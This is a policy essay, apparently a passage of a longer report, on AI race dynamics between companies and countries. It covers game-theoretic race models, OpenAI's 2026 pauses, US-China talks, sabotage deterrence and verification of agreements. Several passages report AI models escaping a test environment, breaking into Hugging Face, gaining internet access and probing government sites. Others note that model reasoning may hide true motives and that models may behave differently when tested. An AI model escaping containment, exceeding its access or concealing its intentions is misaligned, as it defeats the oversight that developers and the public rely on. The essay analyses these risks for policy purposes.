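The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing between countries this way. It disputes that case, arguing that racing makes catastrophe more likely and the opponent more likely to race. The third row is closer to the paper's view. Each side would prefer to be safe if it could count on the other to do the same, so trust can solve the problem without changing what either side wants.

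The percentages depend on the size of the prize, so they have no meaning beyond this example. In this game, unlike in the Armstrong model, an unsafe company can ruin only itself. If it could also ruin its rival, being safe against an unsafe company would be worth even less than 5.4.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had leading language models play it. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did. If they behave the same way outside games, a company or government that asked AI whether to race might get less moderate advice than it would from a group of people.

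*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of how a race can make AI less safe. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance their AI, from pausing to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady but slower pace. Whenever the better of the two AIs is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and the race has no finish line.

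Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year at full speed, and safety research moves at 60% of full speed. If both firms keep to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 6% a year, four percentage points less, and they face no risk of disaster. If the risk from racing is constant, both are therefore better off going slowly when that risk is more than about 4% a year. The risk may have to be higher than that for both to keep going slowly, because each firm would profit from pulling ahead alone.

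Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. When the risk is medium, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but may not end a race that has already begun. They assumed that firms care only about their own profits. Executives who also cared about the harm to others would have more reason to slow down.

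In this model, secrecy makes things worse. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and both firms know this. The concern is realistic because AI companies do use models internally before announcing them, in one recent case for six weeks. The result seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, but the teams in that paper choose only once and cannot act on later information. When competitors can respond to each other, each needs to see whether the other is keeping to a slower pace. Public knowledge of who is ahead may intensify a race that has not yet settled down, while continuing knowledge of what each side is doing helps to keep a race slow.

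### Does safety cost speed?

All these models depend on a trade-off between safety and speed, and there is good evidence that it exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company then tightened its security, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". Automated systems now monitor models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access during much of their training. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that does this monitoring gets about 17% less of that work done.

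But carelessness can also slow a company down. OpenAI had those delays because its earlier precautions had failed. Some safety research also improves the product. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human ratings of their answers, which made chatbots useful enough to sell. The models are about the remaining precautions, which a company would skip if it did not fear disaster, and nobody knows how much those would slow development.

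The models also assume that a team knows how safe its own AI is, which is doubtful. OpenAI relies partly on reading an AI model's written reasoning. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. A company could still believe it had chosen a safety level of 0.9 when the true level was 0.5. Competition would be only part of the problem, because a company with no rivals could make the same mistake.

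### One winner, and how bad it is to lose

The AI market does not yet have a single winner. Several companies sell leading models, and the best model changes often, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point than the original one. That could change if AI takes over much of AI research, because a company with slightly better AI might then improve faster than everyone else and turn a lead of weeks into a permanent one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had built an automated "research intern" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This is some evidence that AI is starting to take over research, but an intern that speeds up every company's research equally would leave their order unchanged.

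High enmity is the most doubtful assumption, at least for companies. An enmity of 1 means that a rival's safe AI is as bad as a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. No one who takes such a catastrophe seriously could sensibly consider losing customers to OpenAI just as bad. If the catastrophe is human extinction, commercial enmity should be close to zero, and the Armstrong model then predicts an almost perfectly safe race unless the companies are nearly level.

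Distrust may explain why companies race anyway. In the model, both teams agree on how safe the leader is. But suppose the follower thinks the leader's AI is only half as likely to work as the leader claims. Conceding is then worth ½*s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, and the leader can take precautions only up to *d*/(½ + ½*e*). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 67%. This follower behaves just like one that trusts the leader's claim but has an enmity of 0.6. The calculation is not in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it follows from the same reasoning.

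Several AI companies began with this sort of distrust. OpenAI's founders believed in 2015 that a non-profit would develop powerful AI more safely than Google, then the leading developer, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. If distrust drives the race, evidence about a rival's precautions would help more than the evidence about capability that rankings provide.

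Some American officials speak as if enmity between countries were close to 1. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, that would mean accepting any risk of disaster to stay in front. The remark was probably rhetoric, and Bessent may have believed that the risk was small. But if the Chinese government takes such statements literally, it has reason to expect no restraint from the United States.

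### How companies have behaved under pressure

Companies seldom admit to cutting precautions because of competition, so most of the evidence comes from employees and changes in policy. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check new models, compared with the six months one tester had for GPT-4. People who knew about the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could well explain some of the reduction, but probably not all of it.

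Changes in written commitments are better evidence, because the companies gave competition as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, under which it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to make it only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This reasoning is close to the follower's in the Armstrong model.

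In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. This also resembles the model, in which only a leader can take precautions without falling behind. But a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise can easily use competition as an excuse. Neither policy change shows by itself that a model became more dangerous.

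Some employees considered the effect serious. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In the same week, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Researchers who resign or warn the public are not a representative sample of employees. Pachocki is harder to dismiss as disaffected, however, because his warning applied to his own company.

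### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also provided the best evidence on the other side, by stopping some of its most important work in the summer and autumn of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face break-in, stopped running leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models; kept its largest planned run on hold |
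| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, a model that might have reached its "critical" level of hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the last pause followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a time even when it has close rivals and no law requires it to. OpenAI later said it had paused "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

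A twelve-day pause gives up little of the lead of about seven months that American models have had over Chinese ones on average, but a larger share of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, the pause fits the Armstrong model quite well, because the leader in that model gives up some of its lead for safety and stops when giving up more would let the follower win. Only a pause longer than its lead would show that the company put safety ahead of winning.

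OpenAI's other motives also make the pauses hard to interpret. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that even more researchers would have left without the August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If so, competition for staff was pushing the company towards caution, an effect missing from all the models described here. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another serious accident could have hurt the sale. It was short of computing power too. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The company's safety concerns may still have been sincere, but a pause might be harder to repeat when these pressures work against it.

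Each time OpenAI paused, something had already gone wrong, and the company decided for itself when to resume. Its rival Anthropic did not follow, saying in August that it did not need to pause if it kept to the safeguards in its 186-page report. This may have been an honest difference of judgement about how safe Anthropic's models were, but outsiders had no good way to tell. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but OpenAI's pause that month went ahead without such coordination.

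Competitors who might have matched OpenAI's pause in training apparently did not know about it for nearly a week. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI had decided on it the previous day, but OpenAI's later account dates it from the 20th. Fudenberg and Koh identified the same problem with hidden capabilities, although in this case the hidden fact was good news.

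### Companies and countries

The race between companies and the race between countries differ in nearly everything that matters in these models:

| | Companies | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Main competitors | Several American firms, with Chinese ones behind | The United States and China |
| What the loser fears | Lost profits, staff and influence | Lost security and economic power |
| Probable enmity | Low, but with much distrust | High in official speeches |
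| Who could make all of them slow down | A government, for the firms it regulates | No one |

Applying lessons from one race to the other is therefore risky. The Armstrong formulas suggest that either race could be dangerous, and that several mildly hostile companies can be as dangerous as two bitterly hostile states. With µ = 2 and public information, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster, and two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 42% chance.

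Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, draw a similar distinction in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They praise commercial competition for driving progress and keeping power from becoming too concentrated, and treat countries' interest in having the most capable systems as a separate matter. These benefits of competition are real, but the models leave them out. A merger of all AI companies would make the race safer in most versions of the Armstrong model, but it would also give one group of people a great deal of power.

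Rivalry between countries makes the race between companies harder to slow. American developers are one another's closest competitors, and an American law could slow them all at once, so none would lose ground to another. The Trump administration has resisted this because of China. "We can't pause," Bessent said, "because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot".

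In the Armstrong model, a country with a large lead has reason to be more careful, because it can take more precautions and still win. Trump's conclusion against slowing down therefore does not follow from the size of the lead, though it would follow if fears about AI are exaggerated, as he believes, or if every extra month of lead is valuable in itself. A small lead would be a stronger argument for not slowing down, but if the model is right, that is also when the race is most dangerous.

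## The case for winning the race, and attempts to limit it

The best-known advocates of racing agree with their critics that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They expect someone to build it anyway, so they care most about who builds it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended a milder version that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Their critics reply that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and that governments have ways to restrain one another.

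### Three reasons to race

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing starts from the claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). To be decisive against a nuclear power, AI would have to prevent it from striking back, for example by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or shooting down whatever it fired. This is a very demanding standard, since even if a defence stops 99 warheads out of 100, the remaining one can destroy a city. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). But nobody can rule out that AI could provide such an advantage, and advocates of racing give three reasons for the United States to reach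 superintelligence first.

One argument for winning the race is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A country a year ahead could stop for six months at the most dangerous stage and still finish first, while a country a week ahead could not.

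Another argument for winning the race is that a rival's victory could make authoritarian rule permanent. A government with superintelligent police and censors might never lose power. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The last argument is that a country that holds back alone hands over the lead. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they don't build one, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as losing control of their own, whether or not China keeps control of it. On those estimates, building is the smaller risk.

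### How well the reasons hold up

A lead in AI makes the technology safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration would do so, and Trump has cited America's lead as a reason not to slow down. Companies have been somewhat more willing to slow down, as OpenAI's short pauses show.

The conditions for a decisive advantage also conflict with the need for time to do safety work. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene before anyone gained such an advantage. A decisive lead therefore requires very rapid progress, perhaps because AI has taken over AI research. At that speed, safety methods that worked on one generation of models might fail on the next within weeks, and a lead of a few months would do much less for safety than it would today.

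The fear of permanent authoritarian rule is reasonable, and Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-led world would be preferable if the United States remained a liberal democracy. They doubt that it would. An AI able to defeat every foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, including Congress and the courts. A race would increase this danger, because a government in a hurry would build the system in secret. Authoritarian rule would still be less likely after an American victory than after a Chinese one, since American institutions have limited their leaders' power for much longer than Chinese ones have. But an American victory would protect democracy only if somebody had first worked out how to keep such a system accountable.

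The argument against holding back alone is the hardest to answer, but the numbers in the example leave out war, which Katzke and Futerman consider the first danger of a race. A state that expected to be at its rival's mercy would have reason to attack the rival's data centres while its own weapons still worked. If building superintelligence also carried a 15% chance of a war as bad as the other outcomes, the total risk would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. The 15% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were losing the AI race regularly turned to military conflict, but players face no real danger when they start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing, unless its leaders could see that the rival's AI was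 improving explosively.

Secrecy would not solve the problem. If spies can steal the leader's models, the rival keeps pace, as the Soviet Union did with help from spies in the Manhattan Project. If they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

In the example, any agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10% would also make restraint the better choice, even with no risk of war. So although the third reason is a good argument against stopping alone, it is a poor argument against stopping by agreement.

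### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the state believes that its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, about 11%. On these numbers, even a poor inspection system would give the state enough confidence to hold back.

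The result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at only 2 because they think the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government that set it at 9 would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would not race. If the value were above 10, the government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, which is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind.

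The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous victory would be. *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive to anyone who accepts both of its premises, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this. It is less persuasive to officials who think the dangers are exaggerated, and it does not address the more common American view that a general lead in technology is useful without being decisive. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but it would do so only if their leaders believed in the danger.

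### When the talk itself is the danger

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* separated the dangers of the rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Such talk encourages governments and companies to cut corners on safety, and makes it harder for researchers in rival countries to work together. It can also start a race, because each side hears the other's speeches and prepares for the worst.

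Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave plausible reasons to expect these effects but did not measure them. Later events only partly support their argument. American officials have repeatedly cited the race when opposing regulation, but an administration that promised "global dominance" also opened talks on AI with China.

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the race to superintelligence a fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear age, and that a US government determined to win would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

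If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's present aims, the 20% in the earlier example is too high, and the case for racing is weaker. But those aims could change quickly, and China's leading companies are only months behind, so its government could start pursuing superintelligence without years of preparation. This is a reason to seek an agreement while China's leaders appear to have other priorities.

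### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both a race to monopoly and a voluntary halt. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They think a monopoly project would provoke an attack, and a moratorium without inspections would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid.

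They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disable the project, in rising steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly damage training runs, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
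4. Missiles or bombs destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this threat already exists and that a defender could do little about it. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on the steps in advance, building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody bombs a centre that only runs chatbots. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable.

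*Against racing to AGI* describes deterrence as a promising alternative to racing because it slows both sides, but says it has serious limits. Sabotage would probably delay advanced AI without stopping it. If companies learned to keep hackers out, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were also skeptical in their April 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

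The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a government would have to strike before the dangerous system existed, based on a guess about a rival's training run. Experts who can test published Chinese models still disagree by months about how advanced they are, and spies would have to judge unfinished ones. A wrong guess could lead a government to start a war needlessly or to attack too late to stop the system.

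There is no public sign that MAIM is already restraining anyone. American companies have openly worked to automate AI research, the step that Hendrycks and colleagues consider most destabilising, and no government is known to have disabled their projects. Rivals may have secretly sabotaged these projects, or may not yet see them as a threat, but either way the companies haven't behaved as if they were deterred.

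### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments began more modestly, with a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first took place during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two sides published eight outcomes. One established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

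The American and Chinese texts on AI are almost identical except for the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese version calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but an incident channel will need shared definitions of much harder terms.

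One of those is "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline between leaders can work without such details because they can talk to each other, but an alert about a runaway AI model might have to reach engineers within hours.

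Scott Bessent described larger ambitions in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a useful start, since each side could learn from the other's tests without handing over its own models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, around a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global regulation of AI there, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

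Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

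In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but the only source for it so far is one official's account.

### Promises by companies and talks at the United Nations

Trump has also asked American companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

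The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord could still reduce the distrust that drives competition between companies if the auditors publish enough for rivals to see who is being careful. The accord does not limit how fast anyone may advance, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty.

In July 2025, China called on other governments to form a world AI cooperation organisation and published an action plan that covers safety standards, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries. The plan is broader than anything Washington has offered and may win China support among countries that fear exclusion. But it includes no limits on training advanced models and no inspections, so it would not by itself slow a race.

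Governments have moved further on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each one. On 21 November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty would not cover the general models that companies are competing to build.

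### What inspectors would have to check

A binding limit on advanced AI would need inspections, because each side would suspect the other of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the task into finding the chips, showing that they are not running a large training run, and proving that test results are authentic. Some means exist for each, with different weaknesses:

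| What to establish | Means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, satellite images, sealed cameras, chips that report their location | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| What the chips are doing | Monitoring devices, power and network records, inspectors, whistleblowers | Training can resemble ordinary use |
| Whether the model in use is the one tested | A digital fingerprint of the model, checked by the chip | A model may behave differently during tests |

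Chips are the easiest part to control because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from known points. A chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, since no signal travels faster than light. Many chips already have security features that engineers could adapt for this.

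Counting chips has to be very thorough, however. Suppose an agreement banned training runs that would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months or more. A state that hid 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, equal to about 171,000 H100s, could finish the smallest banned run in less than eight weeks if it had them in one place. A state that hid 10,000 would need two and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. Inspectors could therefore tolerate a small number of hidden chips but not a large one, and better training methods would gradually lower the number a cheater needed.

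It is harder to see what known chips are doing. Reinforcement learning, for example, resembles running a chatbot for customers, because both involve producing huge numbers of answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six overlapping checks, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six at once. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the equipment. Cryptographers can already prove that a computer ran a particular calculation without revealing all of its data, but the existing methods for AI expose the model's design, which companies treat as secret.

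This problem is common in arms control. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, found that treaties are rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian versions of a technology and when little else depends on that technology.

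Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence would meet both conditions, because a project to build it would need enormous and distinctive data centres. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because in 2026 the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell models to millions of customers, often from the same kinds of data centre. Inspectors might easily detect a very large training run but be unable to tell whether it would produce a superintelligence or a new office assistant. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid that question, but it would also restrict useful products, which would make it harder for both governments to accept.

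In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. A country with the best AI might insist on similar terms.

Rival countries can cooperate in some ways without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose similarly sharing methods for controlling AI, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. These methods can also make a model more useful, so governments would sometimes have to decide whether the added safety was worth helping a competitor.

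### What Europe and middle-sized states could do

No other government could stop the United States or China from racing, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, control supplies that both rivals need. South Korean companies also make much of the memory for advanced chips. Together, the three governments could keep the register of chips that any inspection would depend on. So far they have used their position mainly to enforce American export controls, so China has little reason to trust them to keep neutral records.

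The European Union has a large market and a law, the AI Act, that already applies to foreign developers. Since August 2025 the act has required companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general models they sell in Europe, and to report serious incidents. American companies can comply without losing ground to one another, because the rules bind all of them equally. But the EU cannot regulate a model that a company uses only inside its American offices, and European leaders have recently put more effort into catching up in AI than into slowing anyone down.

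Some researchers would go further and have many countries develop advanced AI together in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project. The European Commission uses the same phrase for a plan to share computing power among European scientists, which would not restrain the two leaders.

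Middle-sized states have had more success as hosts and organisers. Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. Singapore brought researchers from both countries together in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. Austria has led the campaign for rules on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, where its resolution passed by 166 votes to three in December 2024. Such votes cannot bind a great power, but they helped keep the subject under discussion until the Geneva conference agreed to begin drafting.

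Third countries could also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined leading American and Chinese models, and a trusted outside laboratory could check each side's claims without giving its secrets to the other. Beijing might not accept a close American ally in this role, so Singapore or Switzerland may be a better choice. Either would first have to build the expertise and persuade companies to hand over models before releasing them.
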